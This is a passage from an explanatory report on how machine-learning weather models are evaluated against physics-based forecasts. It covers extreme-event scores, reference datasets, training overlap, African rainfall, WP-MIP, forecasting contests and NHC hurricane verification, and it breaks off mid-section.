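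Over all of 2020, the machine-learning models mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. But for record-breaking weather, ECMWF's forecast beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time. The machine-learning models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions outside their training data.

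The main objection to this test is what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A test that covers only days when a record fell can't penalise false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would do well on it. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also tested the cases where the *forecast* broke the record, and compared how the models traded missed records against false alarms. ECMWF's forecast still performed best.

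In October 2026 Zhang joined the objectors to examine the question again. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared ECMWF's high-resolution forecast with three machine-learning models on the weather of 2022, which none of the models had trained on. All four started from the same analyses, and the researchers scored them against those analyses too. For record heat, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead pooled together, they found:

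| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

ECMWF's model correctly forecasts more records than the machine-learning models, but it also gives more false alarms. It generally scores better on observed records alone, the measure used in the 2025 study. The researchers then tried a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes every day but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. ECMWF's model did much worse on this score than all three machine-learning models at longer range.

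The second score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 38 followed by a day of 42 is penalised 4 points, and a forecast of 42 followed by a day of 38 is penalised 12. A city that opens cooling centres when a record looks likely might prefer the opposite weighting, since an unneeded cooling centre does little harm. Whoever picks the score therefore decides how much a missed heatwave matters compared with a false alarm, which seems like a decision for a public body.

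### Scores built for extremes

Statisticians have proposed scores that focus on extremes without rewarding exaggeration. One is the threshold-weighted CRPS. Everyone agrees on a threshold in advance, and the evaluator raises every forecast and observed value below it to that threshold, then calculates the CRPS as usual.

Suppose the record is 40°C and four ensemble members forecast 38, 39, 41 and 43. Clipping raises every value below 40 to 40, so the forecasts become 40, 40, 41 and 43. If the temperature reaches only 38, the ensemble gets a penalty of 0.375 for its false alarm. If it reaches 42, the penalty is 0.875. A second ensemble with every member below 40 gets a penalty of 0 at 38 and 2 at 42. The first ensemble has the lower average penalty whenever the true chance of the 42°C day is above 25%, so always forecasting record heat is not a winning strategy, and neither is never forecasting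 it.

The method needs a range of forecasts, and many models give only one. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts. The only assumption is that a higher forecast should mean a higher outcome. The correction removes constant bias, so a model that always runs two degrees too cool isn't marked down for it. On 2020 data, GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast for every variable, type of record and range they considered.

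This measures how much information a forecast contains, which may be more than a forecaster can extract. The correction is also fitted to the test year, which raises every model's score. When the researchers fitted it on 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020 for two of the models, the ranking mostly held, but the scores fell further short at more extreme thresholds. Using this method on the 2022 records, the October study found no model consistently best. Its breakdown of the errors showed that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and that the models differed mainly in how readily they forecast a record.

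The German Weather Service paid for part of this work through its research programme. Funding outside statisticians to design better scores may be a sensible role for a public agency, even one without the staff to design them itself.

### Which truth?

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so an evaluator has to choose a stand-in for the truth. It can be ERA5, ECMWF's operational analysis (the starting point for its forecasts at the time), or readings from weather stations. WeatherBench 2 scored competing systems against different references. It compared most machine-learning models with ERA5 but ECMWF's own forecasts with the operational analysis, because ECMWF's forecasts would otherwise show an error at the moment they start, before they have forecast anything.

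The most thorough study of the problem for extreme heat is *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026). It compares two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble over all land in 2022, first using the operational analysis as truth. In forecasting three days ahead whether a heat record would be broken, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2's ensemble and 11–21% for GenCast's.

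With ERA5 as the truth instead, the machine-learning models still had a better CRPS overall, but their advantage disappeared at high thresholds. ECMWF's ensemble was now better at forecasting whether a record would be broken at midnight Universal Time, though not at noon. The machine-learning models still missed fewer records.

The two datasets differ on which records happened. ERA5 has 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Google had fine-tuned both ensembles on the operational analysis, and they gave high probabilities to records that appear only in that dataset. These forecasts count as hits against the operational analysis and as false alarms against ERA5. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble on the weather of 2020 when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all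 the models against the operational analysis. Each model seems to have learned the peculiarities of the dataset it was last trained on.

Wessel and colleagues prefer the operational analysis, which comes from a newer model with a finer grid and more observations. To break the tie, they used 5,778 weather stations, on which neither Google model had trained directly. The machine-learning models again outperformed ECMWF's ensemble. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better at forecasting station records and GenCast 7% better, with larger margins for daytime forecasts. However, 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the Google ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. The analyses smooth over local peaks, so scores based on them make all the models look more reliable than they are at a particular place. Stations are also an imperfect test, because they are sparse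 in many regions and both analyses already use their readings.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found similar reversals with a different set of ensembles. Four machine-learning ensembles beat ECMWF's on heat and cold records in 2022 when scored against ERA5. Against the operational analysis, three of them had an overall temperature CRPS 43–61% worse than ECMWF's two days ahead. The exception was WeatherNext 2, the only one of the four that its developers had fine-tuned on that analysis. It also kept its lead on heat records when scored against ERA5, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it lost that lead. The most likely reason is that Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells six times wider, which smooths out the mountains where most of the loss occurred in the other study.

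They also found that, for heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over ECMWF's ensemble came from cases in which no record fell. WeatherNext 2 was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. When records did fall, it did about as well as ECMWF. That is a real improvement, but probably not what most people imagine when they read that a model is better at forecasting record heat.

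This evidence narrows the 2025 finding but does not overturn it. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran Zhang's comparison and found that the result for heat and cold depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had smaller errors than ECMWF's forecast against ERA5 but larger errors against the operational analysis. For record wind, ECMWF's forecast had smaller errors whichever dataset they used. The newer ensembles have a clear lead on heat but an inconsistent one on wind. One of the four was worse than ECMWF's ensemble on wind records throughout, and two others lost their lead for the most extreme winds at long range. The main results of each ensemble study cover a single year, and at Van Velthoven's most extreme heat threshold only 28 cases remained.

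Some errors could remain whichever of the two analyses is used as the reference, because ECMWF produced both from versions of the same model. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (January 2026) describes a mistake in the reference data that was found with the help of a model trained on that data.

### Years the model has already seen

WeatherBench 2 used 2020 as its test year. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on data up to 2017, and the GraphCast version in the main comparison used data up to 2019, so neither model was trained on the test year. Rasp and colleagues also left later years free for independent testing, which matters because a developer can tune a model towards a public test year without training on it, by keeping whichever design scores best.

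Fine-tuning makes the overlap between training and test data harder to see. A model described as trained on data "to 2017" may have been fine-tuned on several later years, so an evaluator needs the cutoff dates for both stages. GraphCast's fine-tuning data included 2020, for example, so a good score for the fine-tuned version on that year is weak evidence of its accuracy on new data.

Different training periods can distort a ranking even when the training and test data don't overlap. In Van Velthoven's comparison, WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, the year before the test, while a small version of GenCast was trained on data only through 2018. Machine-learning models tend to do better with more recent data, so part of WeatherNext 2's lead may come from its later cut-off. A new local record can also be less novel than it sounds, because a global model's training data may include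 similar weather from somewhere else.

### Rain over Africa

The standard benchmark is weakest on rain. ERA5 doesn't take in rain gauge or radar data directly, as it does temperature and pressure readings, and its rainfall often differs greatly from what gauges record. Rasp and colleagues call their rain scores a placeholder. The problem is worse in Africa, which has few gauges and where forecasters might gain the most from a model that doesn't need a supercomputer.

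*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for these conditions. The team came mostly from the research group AfriClimate AI, with members from ECMWF and the universities of Oxford and the Witwatersrand. They used three rainfall datasets that blend satellite and gauge data, and reported results for each separately so that a flaw in one would show up as a disagreement. They applied the same statistical correction to every model, since forecasters would normally see corrected forecasts, and held out two years at a time to check that the correction worked on new data. They split the results by season, elevation and whether a place normally gets at least a millimetre of rain a day in a given month.

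The split between wet and dry places matters because a forecast can easily have a small error in a desert, where little rain falls. Across the whole continent, the results depended on which of the three datasets the forecasts were checked against. The machine-learning models beat ECMWF's ensemble when checked against IMERG, but there was no significant difference against NOAA's dataset. Against CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast was worse than simply forecasting the usual rainfall for the time of year. In wet places alone, the machine-learning models did better than ECMWF's ensemble against all three datasets.

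GraphCast's apparent success in dry areas may be an artifact of CHIRPS, which assigns zero rain to places where the average rainfall is zero. GraphCast predicts "no rain" more readily than the ensembles do. Without the other two datasets, an evaluator could easily have mistaken this for skill.

The typical gain over ECMWF's ensemble was about 5%, but it varied widely by region. For forecasts one day ahead during the June-to-September rains, the gain was more than 15% around Cameroon and Gabon, but it fell to 2–5% at longer range. In the Congo Basin it was a steady 3–5%. Above 2,000 metres the advantage mostly vanished. When measured against NOAA's dataset, ECMWF's ensemble was slightly better there for forecasts of less than a week, probably because its finer grid represents mountains better. A weather service in a country like Ethiopia would miss this if it looked only at a national average.

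Nath and colleagues tested on 2020 to 2025, although fine-tuning had used data up to 2022. They acknowledge some "data leakage", which they accepted in exchange for a larger sample. For their maps they used only 2024 and 2025. Their scores, like those of Biegert, Allen and colleagues, measure what a forecast could achieve after a good local correction. A service that lacks the gauge records or staff to make that correction would get less out of the same model.

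## What did weather services find when they ran the models themselves?

In 2023 ECMWF's scientists installed Huawei's Pangu-Weather on their own computers and tested it with the tools they use on their own model. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) was the first published comparison in which a machine-learning forecast and an operational one started from the same analysis. By contrast, benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2 score forecasts already made by others, many of them started from ERA5 rather than from the daily analysis.

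### ECMWF's test of Pangu-Weather

The team ran ten-day forecasts with Pangu-Weather for the summer of 2022 and the following winter, periods Huawei had not used in training. They also did two control runs. Pangu-Weather works on a 28-kilometre grid and ECMWF's physics-based model on a 9-kilometre one, so the first control ran the physics-based model on a coarser grid to see how much of any difference came from resolution. The second started Pangu-Weather from ERA5, as Huawei had done, to see how much came from the starting data.

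The tests supported Huawei's main claim. Beyond three days, Pangu-Weather's average errors in the northern winter were as low as those of ECMWF's forecast, both for the pressure pattern and for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up. Checks against weather stations in Europe gave similar results. After the researchers corrected both forecasts for bias, Pangu-Weather was better than ECMWF's forecast at distinguishing unusually hot summer days from ordinary ones six days ahead, and about equal on winter cold. Chantry and colleagues called it "a legitimate rival" to ECMWF's model.

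Most of the faults were in the detail. Pangu-Weather's maps were smoother than ECMWF's at small scales, which the ECMWF scientists attributed to training on squared error. It did not forecast rain, so the test left out some of the hardest weather to predict. For the tropical cyclones of 2018, its tracks were about as good as ECMWF's, but its storms were too weak, with central pressures too high and winds too low. It made the same error with Cyclone Freddy in 2023. Two days ahead, it put the storm's centre in the right place but made the winds much weaker and more symmetrical than they were.

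Pangu-Weather also missed more storms than ECMWF's model. Of the 107 cyclones in the 2018 record, ECMWF's forecasts contained 86 five days ahead and Pangu-Weather's contained 61. Nearly all the difference came from weak storms. Of the 51 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, ECMWF's forecasts contained 34 and Pangu-Weather's 33. The track comparison used the same set of cases for every model, so a storm that Pangu-Weather failed to produce did not count against its track score.

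These results are for models from 2023. ECMWF's own cyclone forecasts had already improved considerably since 2018. Developers have since reduced the smoothing and some of the physical inconsistencies, but machine-learning models still tend to make cyclones too weak.

### Separating the model from its starting data

Forecast errors can come from the model or from the analysis it starts from. Weather services usually start their own model from their own analysis, so ordinary scores don't separate the two sources of error. ECMWF's control runs separated them for one model. In late 2024, a WMO working group began the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) to do the same for many models.

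In the design described in *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), each participant makes 122 ten-day forecasts, one every three days through 2024. The organisers chose 2024 because many machine-learning models had trained on data up to 2022, with fine-tuning on later data. Participants run their model from their own analysis and are asked to run it again from ECMWF's. The runs from ECMWF's analysis show how much the models' errors differ when they start from the same data, and comparing one model's two runs shows how much its errors depend on the starting data.

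Germany's physics-based model has larger errors than ECMWF's when each starts from its own service's analysis. When both start from ECMWF's analysis, their errors for temperature about five kilometres up are indistinguishable. On this measure, the German service would gain more from a better analysis than from a better model. All the physics-based models improved when they started from ECMWF's data.

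The researchers scored every forecast against several services' analyses, weighted equally, to avoid favouring any service's own model.

By July 2026 the archive held 42 sets of forecasts from 11 public institutions, produced by ten physics-based models, six machine-learning models and three hybrids. In the hybrids, a physics-based model runs as usual but a machine-learning forecast steers its largest weather patterns. No company had submitted a model, although the organisers would welcome it. WP-MIP is therefore evidence about the companies' methods as public institutions use them, and only indirectly about the companies' products. The Canadian, Japanese and NOAA machine-learning models all follow GraphCast's design, and their errors were close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model even when they started from their own services' analyses. ECMWF's machine-learning model did better still.

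To check for blur, the researchers split the wind about ten kilometres up into features of different sizes and compared the energy in each with the energy in the analysis:

γ = √(average of E_forecast / E_analysis)

E is the energy in features of one size. A ratio of 1 means the forecast contains as much variation at that size as the real atmosphere, and a ratio of 0.5 means the features are about half as strong as they should be. In ten-day forecasts, all the machine-learning models had far too little energy in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. The Chinese model had the lowest average error of the machine-learning models after the seventh day, but it had too little energy even in features 8,000 kilometres across. Its developers had fine-tuned it on forecasts up to ten days long, and its maps resembled the average of an ensemble.

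Because its developers trained it only on single three-hour steps, the German machine-learning model kept more small-scale detail than the others, but its errors grew faster. The Canadian and British hybrids had errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model and kept most of the fine detail. Their temperature errors were still 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the machine-learning forecasts that steered them, probably because sharp features that are slightly out of place add more error than blurred ones.

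The second run is harder to interpret for machine-learning models. The Canadian and NOAA models made smaller errors three to seven days ahead when they started from ECMWF's analysis. They may have benefited from better starting data, or they may simply do better on data like those they trained on, since both had trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses. The German model could settle the question because it had trained only on Germany's own reanalysis, but its forecasts from ECMWF's analysis were not yet available when McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues wrote. If it gains nothing from ECMWF's data, the team plans further fine-tuning experiments with the other two models.

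WP-MIP is a limited guide to dangerous weather. Because forecasts started every three days capture few hurricanes, the project has an optional extension with daily starts. It also covers only single forecasts, although weather services increasingly rely on ensembles.

### Heavy rain around a gauge

WP-MIP scores forecasts on a common grid, but forecasters reading a rain map rarely trust the exact grid cell above a town and look at the area around it instead. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) presents a score that takes this surrounding area into account. Nicholas Loveday works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and Tracy Hertneky at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. They used GraphCast forecasts, started from NOAA's analyses, from an archive built by CIRA and NOAA, and did not run a model themselves.

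They compared these with forecasts from HRRR, a physics-based US model with a 3-kilometre grid, over 973 days from January 2022 to August 2024. The researchers checked both models' forecasts of six-hour rainfall, up to two days ahead, against rain gauges across the United States. The test period starts just after this version's fine-tuning data ends.

The method treats the grid cells around a gauge as members of an ensemble. An area of 21 by 27 kilometres contains 63 HRRR cells. If 16 of them show more than 30 millimetres of rain, the forecast for the gauge is a 25% chance of exceeding that amount. The same area contains only one cell of GraphCast's coarser grid. The researchers scored these forecasts with the CRPS and with its threshold-weighted version, which counts only rain above the 99th percentile of six-hour totals for that place.

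| Area around the gauge | HRRR cells | GraphCast cells | Better on all rain | Better on heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell of each model | 1 | 1 | HRRR for the first day, then mixed | GraphCast throughout |
| About 21 × 27 km | 63 | 1 | HRRR throughout | HRRR at short range only |
| About 63 × 81 km | 567 | 9 | HRRR throughout | HRRR at short range only |

GraphCast scores better than HRRR on heavy rain when the evaluator compares single cells, but worse at short range when the evaluator compares similar areas. The single-cell result comes largely from the double penalty, which counts a storm forecast in slightly the wrong place as both a miss and a false alarm, and which lowers a sharp model's score most. HRRR may lead in the first hours because its starting analysis includes radar data, though Loveday and Hertneky did not test this. At the stricter threshold of the heaviest 0.1%,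 HRRR was significantly better only at six hours ahead over the largest area.

GraphCast also forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a grid cell about 25 kilometres across averages out a local downpour. To see how much, the researchers averaged HRRR's forecasts over a similar area. These averages were also too low, but much less so than GraphCast's forecasts, so the coarse grid explains only part of the shortfall.

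Forecasters can correct for GraphCast's tendency to predict too little rain. When Loveday and Hertneky corrected each model for its usual errors, HRRR still forecast heavy rain better six hours ahead, but its advantage shrank at longer ranges. By the second day, the difference over the largest area was not statistically significant. A service with its own high-resolution model should therefore probably keep relying on it for tonight's flood warnings, but could give GraphCast more weight for tomorrow's.

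### At the forecasters' desks in Germany

The German Weather Service (DWD) built its own machine-learning model, AICON, and from September 2025 its forecasters compared it almost every day with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and with other systems. AICON became fully operational on 2 March 2026, and its forecasts now feed into official weather warnings. The paper *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports both the scores and the forecasters' views. The forecasters were judging a kind of model that was new to them, but their own service had built it, so this was not a check on an outside company.

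Before that, DWD's developers trained a coarse trial version on forecasts up to a day long, which is close to standard practice. In June 2025 it had lower average errors than ICON for most quantities above the ground in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But training on longer forecasts also weakened features smaller than about 1,000 kilometres. The developers therefore trained the final model on single three-hour steps, accepting worse scores to get sharper maps.

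The final version of AICON had mixed scores. It beat ICON on most surface quantities for the first few days, especially in summer, but did worse on surface pressure after about two days and on the pressure pattern higher up, especially in winter. Its rain forecasts were about as good as ICON's, and better for daily totals on the first two days. Successive AICON forecasts for the same day also swung back and forth less often, which makes it easier for a forecaster to commit to a warning.

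The forecasters focused on Germany and central Europe, up to three days ahead. They found AICON about as good as ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure, and useful in daily work. They also noticed things that an average over thousands of stations can't show. AICON often placed local rain maxima correctly, including over hills, but tended to exaggerate the hills' effect. It handled the broad rain of weather fronts better than thunderstorms. It tended to underestimate strong winds, and in a few extreme cases it underestimated peak rainfall, as other models did.

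DWD's researchers take this as support for their choice of sharp maps over low scores, but the support is fairly weak. The forecasters recorded no measurements, so nobody outside DWD can see how often they preferred AICON or how much they disagreed with one another. The trial was also meant to build their trust in this kind of model, which is reasonable for a service about to adopt it but makes their verdict less independent. WP-MIP plans a stricter version, in which meteorologists will judge rain forecasts without knowing which model made them.

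Scores and maps also showed faults that were largely outside what the forecasters had been asked to assess. About three days into a forecast, AICON began to produce unrealistically heavy rain in single grid cells along coastlines, and the number of affected cells grew as the forecast went on. Early versions of ECMWF's machine-learning model had a similar problem. AICON also had problems with Typhoon Sinlaku in the western Pacific in April 2026. Its track forecasts from 9 and 10 April were better than ICON's, but on 12 April, after the storm had begun to strengthen rapidly, part of AICON's track lay outside the range of ICON's ensemble. AICON's forecasts made the storm too weak throughout.

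### Public contests

Two public bodies have gone further and invited developers to compete under rules they set. The China Meteorological Administration chose 14 models from entries by 35 universities, agencies and companies, according to Chang, Mu and colleagues (2025) in *AI Weather and Climate Prediction and Applications*. It scored them on quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity, updated the scores daily and posted monthly reports online, according to The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025). The best models get priority for use by provincial weather bureaus and for access to official data. Since only government agencies may issue public forecasts in China, this gives developers a strong reason to take part. ECMWF, which gives its data away, has no comparable reward to offer.

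Huawei's Pangu-Weather rose from seventh place in January 2025 to second in May, partly through better forecasts of heavy rain in southern China. The version of Pangu-Weather that ECMWF tested does not forecast rain, so Huawei evidently entered a different one, and its ranking is weak evidence of how well the publicly downloadable version performs. The claim that FuXi came first overall comes from its own chief scientist, in Xinmin Weekly (2025). The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) also has a stake in the outcome, because its researchers helped to develop FuXi and another of the top models. It launched a second round in April 2026, with a standard evaluation for forecasts of every length, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026).

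ECMWF has run a forecasting contest, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Each week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rain for the third and fourth weeks ahead. Because they submit before the weather happens, no model can have trained on the answers. The organisers divide the usual range of weather at each place into five equally likely classes, and teams give a probability for each. The score adds up the squared differences between the running totals of the forecast probabilities and of the outcome, which is 0 until the observed class and 1 from there on. Skill is the improvement in this score over a forecast of 20% for every class.

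Suppose a team gives probabilities of 10%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 40%, from the coldest class to the warmest. If the week is in the warmest class, the team scores 0.50 and the plain forecast of 20% for each class scores 1.20, for a skill of 58%. If the week is in the coldest class, the team scores 2.10 and its skill is −75%, so a confident forecast in the wrong direction loses more skill than it would have gained in the right one.

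*AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams had entered 74 models after two 13-week rounds. Only five models beat the plain forecast at both ranges in the first round, and seven in the second. MicroDuet, from a team that included Microsoft, Harvard and MIT, won both rounds. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it beat those forecasts significantly on every quantity at both ranges. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that models relying on past data alone rarely beat ECMWF's forecasts significantly except on rain. ECMWF's strong results for machine learning at ten days have not yet extended to four weeks.

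ECMWF sets the competition's rules, supplies the reference data and enters its own models, one of which was the best of the purely data-driven entries. But ECMWF publishes all the forecasts after each round, so anybody can rescore them, and from the second year it will publish them as soon as submissions close, according to ECMWF (2026). Only about one in eight teams came from weather services.

### What the developers' papers had left out

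Huawei's published tests had not shown whether Pangu-Weather, which was trained only on ERA5, would perform as well when started from the analysis that weather services use every day. ECMWF ran the model from that daily analysis and, as a control, from ERA5. The forecasts from the daily analysis were generally more accurate for about the first four days, though part of the gain may come from ECMWF scoring both runs against the daily analysis.

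Average errors also don't show the direction of an error. Pangu-Weather's forecasts drifted away from the truth at an almost constant rate, and faster than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. A service can correct a steady drift with simple statistics if it knows about the drift. Two days ahead, Pangu-Weather's errors in the pressure pattern over the central Arctic were much larger than ECMWF's, but a score for the whole hemisphere makes this difference look smaller.

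AI and physics-based weather models tend to fail together, which is a problem for a service that hopes to use both. Over Europe, the daily errors of six-day forecasts from Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's model had a correlation of 0.54, and both forecasts for 6 February 2023 were badly wrong. The two models started from the same analysis, and some weather is hard for any model to predict, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

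Only the comparison of starting data required a copy of the model. Anyone with complete global forecasts could have calculated the drift, the Arctic error and the shared failures. A feed limited to cyclones, such as the one Google sent NHC in 2025, would not have been enough to calculate any of these.

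## What did two hurricane seasons of live use show?

In 2025 NHC had only Google's finished cyclone forecasts, so it could not experiment with the model as ECMWF had with Pangu-Weather. But NHC scores every hurricane forecast it issues, along with the models its forecasters consult, and some of its current scoring rules date from 2005 and 2006. It scored Google's model the same way.

### How NHC scores a forecast

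While a storm is active, NHC issues a forecast every six hours, with predictions for eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare these predictions with the best track. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that a prediction counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time predicted. A model is therefore not penalized for predicting that a storm will last two days longer than it did. NHC can't improve its own record by issuing a correction between regular forecasts, because the original forecast is the one scored.

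Google's model may have a small advantage on this measure because Google trained it on past best tracks. It learned to predict the smoothed position that NHC's staff later settle on, whereas a physics-based model simulates the storm itself. The smoothing moves the centre only slightly, so the advantage could matter for forecasts a day ahead but hardly for longer ones.

When NHC compares models, it uses only the forecast times for which every model in the table had a forecast. Over all 148 of its two-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, NHC's average error was 53.4 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), which narrowly missed the official target of 52. On the 135 forecasts it could compare with the models, its average error was 49.2, so the other 13 must have averaged about 97. Those 13 were hard cases for NHC, and the table doesn't show how Google's model would have done on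 them.

NHC also accounts for when a model's output arrives. Its forecast for noon Universal Time goes out at 3 p.m., but the main US global model doesn't finish its noon run until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore use the 6 a.m. run, and a program shifts the predicted track so that its noon position matches the storm's actual position. NHC scores this adjusted version, which can come from a run up to 12 hours old. A model whose output arrives late loses some accuracy this way, which is fair because forecasters can't use a forecast they don't have yet.

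To enter the comparison, a model must have been available at least two-thirds of the time at every forecast range. Google's model qualified, although NHC had no forecasts from it for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific. Missing forecasts don't lower a qualifying model's score, but they might matter to a forecaster who needs the model every six hours.

NHC then measures track skill against its simple statistical baseline. For intensity (maximum wind), it uses a similar model that also accounts for storms weakening over land. Google had no influence over these choices.

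### Track forecasts in 2025

These are the average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles. HCCA is NHC's "corrected consensus", which combines several models, gives more weight to those that have done well, and corrects their usual biases.

| Hours ahead | Baseline | NHC official forecast | Google's model | ECMWF's physics-based model | HCCA | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 170 |
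| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 52.5 | 135 |
| 60 | 241.9 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 83.6 | 66.3 | 117 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 87.4 | 103 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 118.4 | 78 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 162.4 | 59 |

At 48 hours, the official forecast's skill was 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0, or 74%, and Google's model's was 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0, or 78%. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" NHC from 12 to 72 hours, which is a fair description of the difference in skill. But Google's error was 16% smaller than NHC's at two days and 18% smaller at three. The difference looks smaller in terms of skill because skill divides the 7.8-mile gap at 48 hours by the baseline's error of 191.0 miles, while the percentage difference divides it by NHC's error of 49.2 miles.

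The lead shrank to almost nothing at four days. At five days Google's model was slightly worse than the official forecast, with an error of 173.1 miles against 168.5, and HCCA beat both. That ordering is weak evidence because the 59 five-day forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. NHC issues a new forecast for the same storm every six hours, and consecutive forecasts tend to have similar errors.

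The table also can't show how well NHC's forecasters would have done without Google's output, because they had it when they wrote the official forecast. Any help it gave them lowered the official error. Up to three days ahead, though, they would have had smaller errors on average if they had copied Google's forecast.

In the eastern Pacific the pattern was reversed. Google's model and NHC's official forecast were equally accurate for the first day, and then Google's lead grew with range. At four days its error was 56.7 miles against NHC's 77.8, and at five days 87.3 against 111.9, from 49 forecasts. NHC's own average errors there that year were its smallest ever at every range from one day to five. Pooling the two oceans, weighted by the number of forecasts, gives a five-day error of 134 miles for Google and 143 for NHC, a gap of 6%.

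One season is too short to show whether the model is really better at long range in the Pacific than in the Atlantic, because a few long-lived storms account for most of the five-day forecasts in each ocean.

ECMWF's machine-learning model, like Google's, had smaller track errors than the official forecast, according to figures for both oceans combined in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10.

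### Intensity and rapid intensification

Wind speed is harder to forecast than track because it depends on small-scale processes around the storm's core. Google's model forecast Atlantic wind speeds about as well as NHC did, even though most meteorologists would have thought its 28-kilometre grid too coarse. It had smaller errors than the official forecast at 36, 48 and 60 hours (12.3 knots against 13.1 at 48 hours) and the same error at 72. NHC did better at the other four ranges. Google's model led at only three of the eight ranges in NHC's table, although Local 10 reported that it beat NHC on intensity "across most forecast periods".

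In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast had smaller intensity errors than Google's model at every range. From 60 hours onwards, at least one of NOAA's specialised hurricane models, which simulate the storm's core on a fine grid, also had smaller intensity errors than Google's.

The training data probably explains much of Google's success. ERA5 smooths out the strongest winds, so a model trained only on ERA5 learns storms that are too weak. Google also trained its model on the recorded winds of past cyclones. ECMWF's machine-learning model had no such training in 2025, and according to Local 10 it showed no skill in forecasting intensity, despite its good tracks. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that ECMWF introduced in August 2026.

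Average error can also hide the most dangerous cases. NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots (35 miles per hour) in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which made up about 10% of all forecasts. To score these, NHC uses the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose 20 episodes of rapid intensification occur and a forecaster predicts 20, of which 12 are right. That gives 12 hits, 8 misses and 8 false alarms, so the index is 12 / 28, or 0.43. A perfect forecaster scores 1. The index ignores days when rapid intensification was neither predicted nor observed, because those would make any forecaster look good.

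*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) shows that NHC's forecasters beat every model on this measure in 2025, including Google's. Google's model did about as well as an older NOAA hurricane model. Its ensemble was more useful for estimating the probability of rapid intensification. Local 10 reports that it was the best system two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter range. Google changed its storm-tracking software in September, so these figures may mix results from better and worse versions.

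### Did Google's model gain a day?

When Google DeepMind published the model in August 2026, it wrote that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The claim comes from the company's *Nature* paper and is based on storms from 2023 and 2024. NHC's table for 2025 provides an independent check on different storms.

Google's Atlantic track error at 72 hours was 66.5 miles. ECMWF's physics-based model had nearly the same error, 65.2 miles, at 48 hours, so Google's model gained a day over it. HCCA had an error of 66.3 miles at 60 hours, so the gain over HCCA was half a day. HCCA is the fairer comparison for judging what Google's model added, because forecasters already had it.

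The same calculation works for the eastern Pacific and for the official forecast, if we draw straight lines between the ranges NHC reports:

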